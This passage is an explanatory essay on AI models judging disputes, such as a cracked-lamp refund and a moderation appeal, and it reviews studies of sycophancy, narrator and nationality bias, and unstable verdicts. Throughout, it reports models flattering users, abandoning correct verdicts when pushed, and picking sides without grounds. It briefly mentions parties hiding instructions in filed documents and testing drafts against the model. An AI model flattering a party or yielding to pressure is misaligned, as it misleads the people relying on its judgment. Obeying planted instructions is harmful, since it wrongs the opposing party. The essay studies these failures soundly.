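Clearing both narrators isn't always a contradiction. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner, and in the rewritten version the mother asks whether she was wrong to take a "much-needed" night out. A reasonable person might think neither did anything terrible. The prompt allowed only two answers, at fault or not at fault, so the only way to give that verdict was to clear them both. GPT-4o's rewriting may also have made some wrongdoers more sympathetic than they were in the original story.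 The 48 percent figure therefore probably overestimates how often the models contradicted themselves about who was right.

The same test gives more complicated results on newer models. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used 1,000 of the pairs. They gave each story to four models through the API, which developers use to send prompts from their own software, and through the apps the public uses.

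| Cleared both narrators | Through the API | In the consumer app |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Three of the four models sided with the narrator much more readily in the app. Klem and Peters suspect that companies instruct their apps to be warm and supportive, but they couldn't test this, and DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since three runs in the apps agreed 91.4 percent of the time on whether a model had cleared both narrators.

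In the lamp dispute, the marketplace and the buyer may therefore get quite different answers from the same model, because the marketplace would use the API and the buyer would ask the app. The buyer could enter the dispute already convinced that the app's answer was an impartial judgment in her favor.

More reasoning may make models fairer to both sides. Klem and Peters ran Claude and DeepSeek without extended reasoning. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) reports less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers. The study was a five-week course project on a single model, so it is only weak evidence.

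The narrator's mood also makes a difference. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 Reddit stories in two ways. They first asked each model to evaluate "the narrator", as a stranger. Then they sent the same story with no instructions, as a user would. The models failed to fault the user in 27.7 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3 percent (Llama 3.3 70B) of the stories in which they had faulted the stranger. Changes in the opposite direction were rare.

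Some of that gap may exist because only one version asked for an evaluation. The next comparison avoids this problem because the models replied to a user both times, with and without a note about how the user had been feeling. The share of withheld criticism rose by a further 12.9 points on average when the user was lonely, 10.3 points when the user was distressed and 7.8 points when the user was joyful. Since joy had more than half the effect of loneliness, part of the effect may come from mentioning feelings at all.

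Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least affected when the note came from the system, but its rate rose by 16 points when users described their own distress. Li and colleagues studied advice rather than rulings, but complaints often open with how upset the customer is, so an operator should check whether removing that opening changes the verdict.

Another weakness of one-sided accounts is that the model often has to interpret what an absent person meant. For *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote 24 short prompts about situations that nobody could settle from the information given, such as a supervisor who has turned cold in two meetings for no stated reason. They collected 72 answers from GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash, and only nine left the question open. Most of the others recommended an action that made sense only on one reading of the situation, often after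 a "maybe" or "possibly".

The models built on the narrator's own interpretation in 13 of 36 first-person answers and 7 of 36 third-person ones. But they replaced it with a different interpretation, stated just as confidently, in 3 first-person answers and 6 third-person ones. In total, they settled on a single interpretation in 16 first-person answers and 13 third-person ones, so taking the narrator out of the prompt made them less agreeable but not much more cautious. If the buyer asks why the seller took three days to reply, "he's hiding something" and "he's probably just busy" are both guesses. The study is small, one author did the coding, and the models date from March 2025, so the exact shares matter less than the kind of mistake.

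### Whether people still want to make up

Agreeable answers might do no harm if people discounted them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people, described in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*.

In one experiment, 804 people read a Reddit dilemma in which the forum had blamed the poster, imagined being that person, and read an AI reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. Participants in both then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

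| Sycophantic group compared with the other group | Imagined conflict | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---:|---:|
| Belief that they were right | +2.04 points (62% higher) | +1.04 points (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points (28% lower) | −0.49 points (10% lower) |

The live chat better reflects ordinary life, and its effect on people's willingness to repair the conflict is about a third as large. Half a point on a seven-point scale is still notable after one short conversation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the final version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that a single interaction reduced this willingness.

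The two original experiments compared an agreeable AI with a critical one, so they can't show how much of the gap came from the first AI's flattery and how much from the second's criticism. They also measured what people intended, not whether anyone apologised. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and an AI that made them keener to apologise would not have helped them.

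In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view, which might explain the effect. This looks like a small-scale failure to hear both sides. Participants still rated the sycophantic answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted that AI more and were more willing to use it again.

These experiments concerned personal relationships, but chatbots could do similar harm in commercial disputes. A buyer who would have accepted $40 for a cracked lamp might refuse it after a chatbot assures her she is entirely in the right. If the seller has also asked a chatbot, both may be surer of winning, leaving a mediator with fewer settlements that both would accept.

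### Identity, language and resources

A model's judgment could depend on where a party comes from even if it doesn't depend on who is narrating. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how much they agreed with 4,800 short texts on social and political topics. Each model rated every text once with no source and nine times with a different supposed author each time, such as "a person from France" or another AI model.

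All four models agreed less with texts when the supposed author was from China. DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop. Its agreement was 6.18 points lower on a 100-point scale than when no source was given, and 24.43 points lower on international politics. In one case, it rated its agreement with a text supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when the author was "a person" and 0 percent when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle.

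The bias also depended on the subject. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek Reasoner agreed slightly more with texts labelled as written by Chinese authors than with unlabelled ones. So a model that shows no nationality bias in one kind of dispute may show it in another. The models tested are now old and were rating political opinions, and nationality is much less relevant to a dispute over a lamp. Including nationality in the prompt would still be foolish when the returns policy doesn't mention it.

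Names may be less of a problem than explicit labels. In the experiment by Rabbani and colleagues on judging speakers, names that suggest a gender or ethnic background barely changed one older model's answers. But that test used trivia questions, where little depends on trusting the speaker.

A person's language or dialect still shows in their writing after their name is removed. Farzi and colleagues used only English text, as did *ELEPHANT*, so their results may not hold for other languages. Klem and Peters cite earlier work in which sycophancy varied between Arabic and English and was particularly high towards users presented in the prompt as Hispanic. Extra flattery would be bad for a user who needed to hear that her claim was weak.

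Translation can also weaken one side's case. If the seller writes in Polish and the marketplace translates his reply before the model reads it, "the box was undamaged" could become "the box was fine", which is vaguer and easier to dismiss. He may never see the translation. Letting him check it would take a day or so and would catch some of these errors.

Good writing is harder to treat as irrelevant, because clear writing makes good evidence easier to find. It becomes a problem when it makes up for missing evidence. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas from Reddit. The models usually picked a winner between two opposing arguments, even though they could declare a tie, and the quality of the reasoning and its presentation influenced their choice. When one model was given only bare answers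 such as "yes" and "no", it gave both very low scores.

Each model judged arguments of up to 100 words written by another copy of the same model, so the experiment doesn't measure how a judge treats a badly written complaint. But it suggests that presentation could decide a dispute when the evidence is evenly balanced, for example if the buyer submits four tidy paragraphs and the seller writes "was fine when i sent it".

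AI drafting could narrow this gap. A seller who struggles with English can ask a free chatbot to turn his notes into a clear reply, which used to require a helpful friend or a lawyer. But the draft may be worse evidence than his notes if the chatbot leaves out his doubts or adds a detail he doesn't notice. A label saying that AI wrote the draft could also lower the judge's trust in it, as the label "LLM" did in Rabbani and colleagues' experiment.

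Having more money is a bigger advantage when a party can test its arguments on the model before filing them. Suppose that in a close case each new draft of an argument has a one in three chance of winning, independently of the others. A buyer who files her first draft wins a third of the time. A merchant who can try ten drafts on the same model has a 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98 percent, chance of finding at least one that wins. The merchant's advantage would be smaller in practice because real drafts would resemble each other more than this. But a merchant with hundreds of disputes a month also has more past verdicts than a one-time buyer from which to learn which arguments work.

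A party may also hide instructions in a document, hoping the model will follow them instead of judging the case.

An operator can test for most of these disparities with its own files. It could take 200 old disputes, change only the seller's name, dialect or spelling, and count how many verdicts change. It should also run the unchanged files twice to see how many verdicts differ by chance. The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. If 11 of 12 changed verdicts go against the seller with the spelling mistakes, chance is unlikely to explain the pattern.

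### Remedies and their costs

Rewriting each account in a neutral third person before the model judges it does little on its own to stop the model from clearing both sides. In such a rewrite, "I opened the box and saw the crack" becomes "The buyer reports seeing a crack on opening the box". When *ELEPHANT* rewrote the Reddit stories this way, the share of conflicts in which GPT-4o cleared both narrators fell only from 40 to 35 percent, and for Llama-70B it rose from 67 to 68 percent.

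Those results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that models criticise a stranger much more readily than a user. One possible explanation is that changing "I" to "she" removes the user whom the model might flatter but keeps her slanted choice of facts. The wording of the question could also matter, since *ELEPHANT* required a one-word verdict and Li and colleagues let the models comment freely.

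The detached version isn't a reliable standard of fairness either. When Li and colleagues asked models to evaluate a stranger, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found fault in 94 percent of the stories and Qwen2.5-7B in 58 percent, so at least one of them was too harsh or too lenient.

Rewriting requires another run of a model, which costs little, but it also loses some accuracy, and that loss may be serious. The rewriter could drop the words "saw the crack before I touched it", or turn the seller's "I always use two boxes" into a claim that he used two boxes this time. Each party should therefore see the neutral version of their own account before the judge does.

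Hearing both sides supplies facts that a one-sided account leaves out. The extra computing is cheap, and the main drawbacks are delay and a new opportunity for pressure. In a customer complaint, the buyer has to wait for the seller to answer, and the operator needs a rule for sellers who never do. In a quarrel between neighbours or former partners, telling the other person about a complaint can put the complainant at risk.

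A chatbot giving private advice usually can't hear the other side. It can ask what the other person would say, or write out that person's case. *ELEPHANT* found that GPT-4o was less likely to accept the user's framing when instructed to "generate two opposite perspectives". On posts where Reddit had blamed the user, GPT-4o accepted the user's framing more often than people did, and the instruction reduced that gap from 34 to 16 points. But some people, especially upset ones, don't want a debate. The chatbot's account of the other side also can't provide new evidence, such as a photograph, so the chatbot would be more honest if it said which facts only the other person could supply.

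Showing a model both sides of a dispute isn't enough to remove the narrator's advantage. The Wikipedia transcripts contained everyone's messages, and changing one name to "Me" still shifted the blame. A marketplace should give both parties the same kind of label, such as "Buyer" and "Seller", and make sure neither is the "user" talking to the model.

If the judge tends to favour whichever account comes first, the operator can randomise the order. Radharapu and colleagues similarly reversed the order of the two positions in half of their cases. Suppose that in 20 of 100 disputes between buyers and sellers, the first account wins simply because it is first. If the buyer always goes first, buyers win all 20, whereas with random order each side wins about ten.

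Random order is fairer to sellers as a group and costs nothing to run. But the judge still decides the same 20 disputes for a bad reason, and another seller's good luck is little comfort to a seller who loses one of them. Random order can also make a file harder to follow, since a reply makes less sense before the complaint it answers. Clear dates on each message would help.

The most demanding remedy is to run both versions and let the model decide only if they agree. It catches contradictions in the individual case, which randomising can't do. In the invented example of 100 disputes, if the narrator never lost both times, the model would decide 65 disputes and people would decide 35. Using the earlier invented prices of $1 for a model's review and $60 for a person's, the bill would be

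100 × 2 × $1 + 35 × $60 = $2,300,

compared with $100 for a single run of the model and $6,000 for human review of every case.

The cost depends heavily on the model. At the rates Klem and Peters measured through the API, Gemini 3 Flash would send at least 11 disputes in 100 to a person, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash would send at least 82. The bill would be at least $860 with Gemini and $5,120 with DeepSeek. These are minimums because the rates leave out conflicts in which a model blamed both narrators. But the rates come from one-sided stories about blame, and a model given both accounts, photographs and a written policy might contradict itself less often.

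A model can give the same verdict on both versions of a case and still be wrong. If it misreads the returns policy or is biased against a dialect, it will make the same error in both. Comparing the verdicts is a good way to decide which cases need human review, but the operator should also have people check a random sample of the cases where the verdicts match.

The operator must also decide what happens to the $80 while a case is open. If the seller keeps the money until a person reviews the case, every disagreement between the two versions favors the seller temporarily, or permanently if the buyer gives up waiting. Holding the money itself and setting a deadline for the human decision would keep the marketplace from favoring one side when its judge is uncertain.

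## Whether the same case gets the same verdict

A marketplace that presents the lamp dispute to its model twice, once from each side, may get two different verdicts even if the model isn't biased toward either side. Models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. Their answers also depend on how somebody tells the story and how the operator asks for the verdict. It helps to know which of these changed the verdict, because each needs a different remedy.

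### Chance

Operators can turn a setting called temperature down to zero, which makes the model pick the most probable next word every time, but the answers can still vary. One likely reason is that the servers may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and the tiny rounding differences can change which word is picked when two are almost equally probable.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models pick the same winner each time they are asked the same question. They used 500 questions from US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. Each question gave the facts and the best arguments for both parties, and each model answered it 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners on different runs for 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o for 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 for 50.4 percent.

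Those were hard cases and old models, and the measure is strict, because one different answer in 20 runs is enough to count a case as inconsistent. Suppose a model finds for the same party 95 percent of the time. The chance that it gives both answers in 20 runs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, but the chance that two people with identical cases, each judged once, get different verdicts is only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5 percent.

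Newer models still sometimes give different verdicts on the same case. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine of them on borderline moderation cases and similar tasks. Repeating the prompt changed 1.1 percent of verdicts for Claude 4.6 Opus and 11.7 percent for Grok-4.1 Reasoning. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a model called Luna gave the same judgment both times on 71 of 82 items.

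Chance can also affect the steps before a verdict. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the legal issues in court judgments, and its lists from two runs overlapped by 78.3 percent on the F1 measure, about as much as its lists overlapped with a human expert's. If an AI system prepares an arbitrator's list of issues, a second run might produce a different list.

### How somebody tells the story

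Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite their 2,939 Reddit stories in 11 ways meant to keep the conflict the same. They then collected 129,156 verdicts on the rewritten stories from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5.

| Change to the story | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---:|
| Trivial edit, such as a sentence about the weather | 7.5% |
| Sentence meant to persuade | 10.8% |
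| New point of view | 24.3% |

Without any edits, the models' verdicts varied across three runs on 4 to 13 percent of stories, so van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits change verdicts no more often than chance does. But three runs are more likely to include a disagreement than a single new run is to differ from their majority. If a model gives an unusual answer one time in 20, three runs will disagree about 14 percent of the time, while a new run will differ from the majority only about 6 percent of the time. By that reasoning, chance explains roughly three to six of the 7.5 points, and trivial edits probably have a small effect.

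Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. Third-person versions flipped 27.3 percent of verdicts, and first-person versions without the forum's slang flipped 21.3 percent. But the researchers also adapted the question to each version. For third-person stories, the models chose between labels such as "Main_At_Fault" instead of the forum's "You're the Asshole", which may explain some of the flips.

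Many flips also did not change whether the narrator was to blame, for example when a verdict moved from "the other person is at fault" to "no one is at fault". Only 55 percent of the point-of-view flips did, which is about 13 percent of all the verdicts on those versions. That is still a lot for a change that adds no facts.

Some of the persuasive sentences backfired. Adding sentences such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone by 4.3 percentage points, as intended. But adding sentences such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" also raised it, by 1.9 points.

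In one story, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. He ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When the rewrite replaced his question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, those three models blamed him instead, and Claude called him "paternalistic".

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. People often do the same, and it can be reasonable, since the rewrite removed the man's doubts as well as adding confidence. The average effect is small, but a seller whose standard reply begins "We did nothing wrong" gains little from that opening and may lose a few cases because of it.

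### How the operator asks

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then kept the stories fixed and changed the procedure. Their usual prompt asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. One alternative asked for the explanation first. Another moved the same instructions into the system message, where developers put standing instructions. A third gave the model the story with no instructions.

On 100 unedited stories, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8 percent of verdicts, moving the instructions changed 22.5 percent, and removing the instructions changed 55.0 percent. In the full sample of 1,200 original and rewritten stories, the structured procedures agreed with each other 67.6 percent of the time. Only 35.7 percent of cases got the same verdict under all three alternatives, mainly because one of them had no instructions. Under the three structured procedures alone, each model gave matching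 verdicts in 59 to 68 percent of cases.

The unstructured results call for some caution because GPT-4.1-mini converted the free-form advice into verdicts, and its labels matched one human rater's only 47.5 percent of the time and another's only 55.9 percent. It was much better at identifying whether the advice blamed the narrator at all. By that measure, 1,715 narrators went from blamed under the usual prompt to cleared under the alternative procedures, and only 395 went the other way.

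The sample also makes the problem look worse than it is. It contains equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, but in the full collection more than half of verdicts blame the other person, and those are the most stable. At least one change of procedure flipped 40.5 percent of them, compared with about 80 percent of the rest. Weighting these rates by the mix of verdicts in the full collection would lower the overall share of flipped verdicts from about 71 percent to about 58 percent. Procedure clearly matters, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva's claim that it matters more than anything else rests partly on comparing this difficult sample with an easier one.

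A prompt change that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. Moving the instructions flipped 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11 percent of Claude 3.7's. Asking for the explanation first produced more verdicts of shared or no blame, while putting the instructions in the system message produced more that blamed one side alone. An engineer who reorganizes a prompt could therefore change who gets refunds, even if the returns policy stays the same.

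More reasoning might seem likely to help, but in these tests it made little difference:

| Standard model | Same verdict under all three structured procedures | Reasoning model | Same verdict under all three structured procedures |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 58.6% | DeepSeek R1 | 61.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 59.6% | QwQ-32B | 64.0% |
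| GPT-4.1 | 58.9% | o3-mini | 78.4% |

The Claude and DeepSeek rows are the fairest comparisons because each pair shares an underlying model. The OpenAI models differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not explain o3-mini's lead.

The reasoning models' written thoughts help identify unstable cases. When a model rechecked its reasoning under all three procedures, its verdicts matched 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent when it rechecked under none of them. Different models tended to recheck on the same stories, which suggests that difficult stories caused both the rechecking and the instability. All these models are now old, and newer ones may have improved.

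### When the loser objects

A losing party who can reply to the model will often say that the verdict is wrong. Sometimes the party is right, so a good judge should correct its mistakes without giving in to pressure.

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each a conflicting answer with reasoning from another model. When the conflicting answer came as a user's reply, the models adopted it 56.1 percent of the time on average. When they saw both answers side by side and had to pick the better one, they chose the conflicting answer 43.6 percent of the time. Only GPT-4o mini chose it more often in the side-by-side comparison. The most effective reply, "The answer should be C", gave no reasons and succeeded 84.5 percent of the time.

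After that blunt reply, the models abandoned 92.9 percent of their wrong answers and 75.7 percent of their right ones. About half of the original answers were wrong, and the reply was right whenever the original was wrong, so giving in improved accuracy in this experiment.

Giving in this often would do great harm to a judge that is usually right. Suppose a model decides 100 refund disputes, gets 85 right, and every loser insists on the opposite verdict. At these rates, the model would correct 14 of its 15 mistakes but spoil 64 of its 85 correct verdicts, leaving only 35 right. With a side-by-side comparison, it would correct 8 mistakes and spoil 26 correct verdicts, leaving 67 right. The rates come from older models and from questions on which models disagreed, so the numbers in a real marketplace would probably be different. But when most verdicts are right, even a fairly low rate of giving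 in can do more harm than good.

*Jagged Judges* tested newer models with several kinds of objection, from mild doubt to a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. After a single objection, GPT-5 changed 32 percent of its verdicts and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7 percent. With up to ten rounds of scripted objections, models changed 25 to 71 percent of their verdicts. When other models wrote objections tailored to the judge's replies, the judges changed 62 to 91 percent, counting a verdict as changed if any of three persuading models succeeded.

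The researchers chose cases that were likely to be difficult. On an ordinary sample from one of their datasets, scripted pressure changed 12 to 20 percent of verdicts, compared with 18 to 29 percent on the difficult cases. The tailored objections worked about equally well on both.

Under scripted pressure, 56 to 63 percent of verdict changes moved away from the right answer. *Jagged Judges* concludes that the models' tendency to please overpowers accurate reassessment, but this figure alone can't establish that. If a judge is right 80 percent of the time and changes its verdicts at random, 80 percent of the changes will be for the worse. If only 60 percent are, the judge has some ability to tell which of its verdicts are wrong. Operators still have reason to worry, because the pressure made the verdicts less accurate overall.

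Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, more cleanly distinguished models correcting an error from models giving in to the user. They replayed the same conversation with and without the user's objection to subtract changes that would have happened anyway. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation after an objection. Under most of the polite objections, 70 to 91 percent of its replies showed new working, and 85 to 94 percent of those ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched without any working, a difference that a simple count of changed answers would not show. When a user stated the opposite opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

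The kind of objection also matters. On 240 short moral stories, a user's contrary opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of switching verdicts by 38.1 points, while a mild challenge that didn't name the other verdict raised it by only 4.7. A company that tested such a judge only by asking "Are you sure?" could miss most of the problem. For Haiku 4.5, the challenge had the larger effect (21.7 points against 13.1). Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts in response to either.

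Models under pressure also tended to answer "no" more often, whether the question was "was the action wrong?" or "was the action acceptable?", so pressure tended to shift the verdict in opposite directions depending on the wording.

A model can check whether the buyer's objection in the lamp dispute contains anything new, such as a damage report from the carrier or a clause overlooked in the first verdict, even though it can't verify the verdict by calculation. If the buyer only repeats that she is right, the verdict should stand.

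### How consistent people are

People are inconsistent too, but they are hard to test in the same way, because a judge who gets the same file again will remember it. Most evidence about people compares different judges, or the same judge on different cases. *Jagged Judges* has no human comparison for its objections.

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) modelled the decisions of individual bail judges and estimated that two of them would disagree in 94 percent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites the better-known finding that favourable parole rulings became rarer as a session went on and recovered after judges' meal breaks, but it also cites a reply that attributes much of this pattern to the order in which cases came up.

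Models can be more consistent than judges when the law gives a clear answer. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro almost always followed the law in its test cases, and that even GPT-4o did so 90 percent of the time, much more often than the human judges. But GPT-4o gave both answers to 43 percent of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions. The tests differ in other ways, but it makes sense that a model would be more consistent when a rule settles the case than when experienced judges are divided.

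A model that follows rules strictly may still decide cases differently from a judge. *Judge AI* (2026) varied the precedent and how sympathetic one party was in an appeal, then compared models' decisions with those of judges and students. In 12 of its 14 replications, the models' decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'.

### Whether a flip in an unclear case is a fault

If the returns policy entitles the buyer to a refund, a model is wrong whenever it refuses one. When either verdict would be reasonable, it is less clear what is wrong with giving different verdicts on the same case. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the models Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested and found none of the analysis unsound. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument.

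A losing party is entitled to a decision based on reasons, even when either outcome would have been acceptable. If the same file would have produced the opposite result a minute later, the stated reasons don't fully explain why she lost. Virginia's Supreme Court removed a judge who had settled a hard custody dispute by tossing a coin. One could still say that the loser of a close case hasn't been wronged, because she got one of two acceptable decisions, and courts already accept something similar when they assign such a case to one judge rather than another.

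The cause of a flip also affects how unfair it is. Random flips should hurt buyers and sellers about equally over many cases. Flips caused by the wording of a story favour people who know which wording works, and flips caused by an objection favour people who keep arguing. A party can also exploit random flips if it can resubmit the case until it wins.

An operator could hide the variation by saving the first verdict and returning it whenever the same file comes in. This stops people from getting a new verdict by resubmitting it, but the first verdict was still arbitrary, and adding a comma to the file could produce a different one. It would be more honest to treat a changed verdict as evidence that the case is close, and to handle close cases differently.

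### Repeating the question

The simplest way to reduce the effect of chance is to run the model several times and take the majority verdict. This helps most in cases where the verdict was already fairly stable. If each run favours the buyer with probability 0.9, she wins a majority of five runs 99 percent of the time. If the probability is 0.55, she wins a majority only 59 percent of the time.

It also can't correct an error that the model makes every time. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 25 of 30 questions about contracts consistently across 12 responses, but four of those answers were wrong.

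Repetition is more useful for finding close cases. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, a rewrite was about twice as likely to flip the verdict on stories where a model's repeated verdicts varied as on stories where they hardly varied. Huang and Zhang found the same pattern with objections, where a contrary opinion had an effect about 40 points larger if the model's earlier answers had been split. But some verdicts flipped under pressure even on stories where all 21 of a model's earlier answers had agreed.

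### Panels of models

A panel of different models should help if they make different mistakes. They often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with a standard formula:

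effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

Here k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Human annotators scored 5.8 on the same measure. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a less severe problem, with ten models equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

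Kohli's panel of nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member was right 71.8 percent of the time. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel. Comparing the panel with its best member is a little harsh, since an operator may not know in advance which model is best. The nine models averaged 67.5 percent, so the panel did better than a model picked at random would on average.

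Like repetition, a panel may be most useful for sorting cases. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9 percent of them, which implies that they were right on only about 63 percent of the others. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the majority among nine models predicted which verdicts would change under pressure better than repeated runs of one model did. An operator still shouldn't treat unanimity as proof, because about one in 11 of the unanimous verdicts in Kohli's study was wrong.

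### Letting the model decline

A model could decline to decide when a case is too close or the evidence too thin, but offering that option isn't enough. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's prompts let the models answer that they needed more information, yet the models withheld a verdict in only 0.2 percent of cases when they had to explain first, and in 2.0 percent when the instructions were in the system message. Without instructions, the models gave no clear verdict in 21.0 percent of cases, though the classifier probably overcounted these.

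*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes a similar failure in fact-checking. The judges had the option to rule that the evidence conflicted, but they often picked a side, and many did so after listing evidence for the other side. More capable models may not solve this. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that more accurate models were no better at judging when to abstain, although the models it tested are now old.

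The operator can instead make the decision for the model by accepting only verdicts that stay the same under two or three prompt formats, a check similar to the party-swap test. At the rates van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured for standard models, comparing three structured formats would hold back 32 to 41 percent of cases, though their sample contained more fragile cases than usual.

Some of those cases may need better evidence more than they need another judge. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a system for factual questions that searches the web and tries again when the model's confidence is low, and passes the question to a person only if confidence stays low. In its tests, searching let the model answer more questions while keeping its error rate under control. A web search wouldn't help with the lamp, but the marketplace could ask the carrier for its damage report before asking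 an employee to choose between the buyer and the seller.

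## Appeals and human review

An operator's own checks will miss some wrong verdicts. An appeal lets the person who lost point them out.

In another version of the neighbourhood quarrel, Priya did nothing wrong. She only quoted Owen, writing "'Too stupid to read a map': this is how Owen talks to people", but a model mistook the insult for hers and removed the comment. She has to know what happened before she can get it back. She might notice that a comment is missing, but if the platform instead shows it to fewer people, she may never find out unless somebody tells her.

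She also needs to know which of her words were flagged, because a notice that just quotes the harassment rule leaves her guessing. If she knows she was flagged for calling Owen too stupid to read a map, she can answer that she was quoting him. She needs a place to give that answer and link to Owen's message. Otherwise, the reviewer may get the same file that misled the model.

To be able to disagree, the reviewer needs time to read the thread and the authority to restore the comment. The remedy also has to come in time. If the group votes on the cycle lane on Friday and Priya's comment returns the following Tuesday, it can no longer affect the vote. The platform should also delete the violation from her record so that it doesn't count against her next time.

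When granting an appeal would take something from another person, that person needs a hearing too. If the buyer of the cracked lamp appeals with a new photograph, the seller should have a chance to see it and reply before anyone takes $80 from him.

### What an overturn rate measures

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse. Suppose a model gives 10,000 verdicts, of which 800 are wrong, and some of the losers appeal:

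| | People | Appeal | Win the appeal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrongly ruled against | 800 | 200 | 120 |
| Rightly ruled against | 9,200 | 460 | 46 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | 660 | 166 |

The overturn rate is 25 percent (166 of 660 appeals). But 600 of the wronged people never appealed, 80 appealed and lost, and the reviewers created 46 new errors by reversing correct verdicts. That leaves 726 errors, so the process reduced the error rate from 8 percent to about 7.3 percent.

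Anyone who mistook the overturn rate for the error rate would think the model was wrong three times as often as it is. Dividing the 166 reversals by all 10,000 verdicts gives 1.7 percent, which is far too low. The overturn rate really depends on three other numbers:

overturn rate = w × c + (1 − w) × m

The share of appellants who win is wc + (1 − w)m, where w is the share of appellants whom the model wrongly ruled against, c is the share of those people who win, and m is the share of the other appellants who win. For example, if w is 0.30, c is 0.60 and m is 0.10, the share who win is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.10, or about 0.25.

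Suppose the reviewers get lazy and approve nearly all of the model's contested verdicts. They reverse 30 of the 200 wrong verdicts and 23 of the 460 right ones. The overturn rate drops to 8 percent, and the number of remaining errors rises to 793. The company could truthfully announce that 92 percent of its contested decisions had survived review.

To estimate the error rate, the company needs careful people to review a random sample of all verdicts, including those nobody appealed. In a sample of 400, it would expect to find about 32 wrong verdicts, or 8%, with a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points.

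### Rights under EU law

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has the most detailed rules on appeals against platforms. Article 17 requires a hosting service to give "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes or demotes a post, restricts payments or suspends an account (Council of the EU, 2022). The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule and why the content broke it, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision.

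Article 17 protects the person whose content or account the service restricts, so it doesn't cover Owen, who reported Priya. If he reports content as illegal, Article 16 entitles him to learn the decision, whether the service used automation to reach it, and how to challenge it, but not to the full statement of reasons. Neither article requires the service to disclose which model it used or how confident the model was.

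Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets both the user who posted the content and the person who reported it complain to the platform about its decision, free of charge, for at least six months. The platform must give a reasoned answer to the complaint. Qualified staff must supervise that answer, and it can't be decided by automated means alone. These rules cover only the complaint, so a model may still make the first decision alone.

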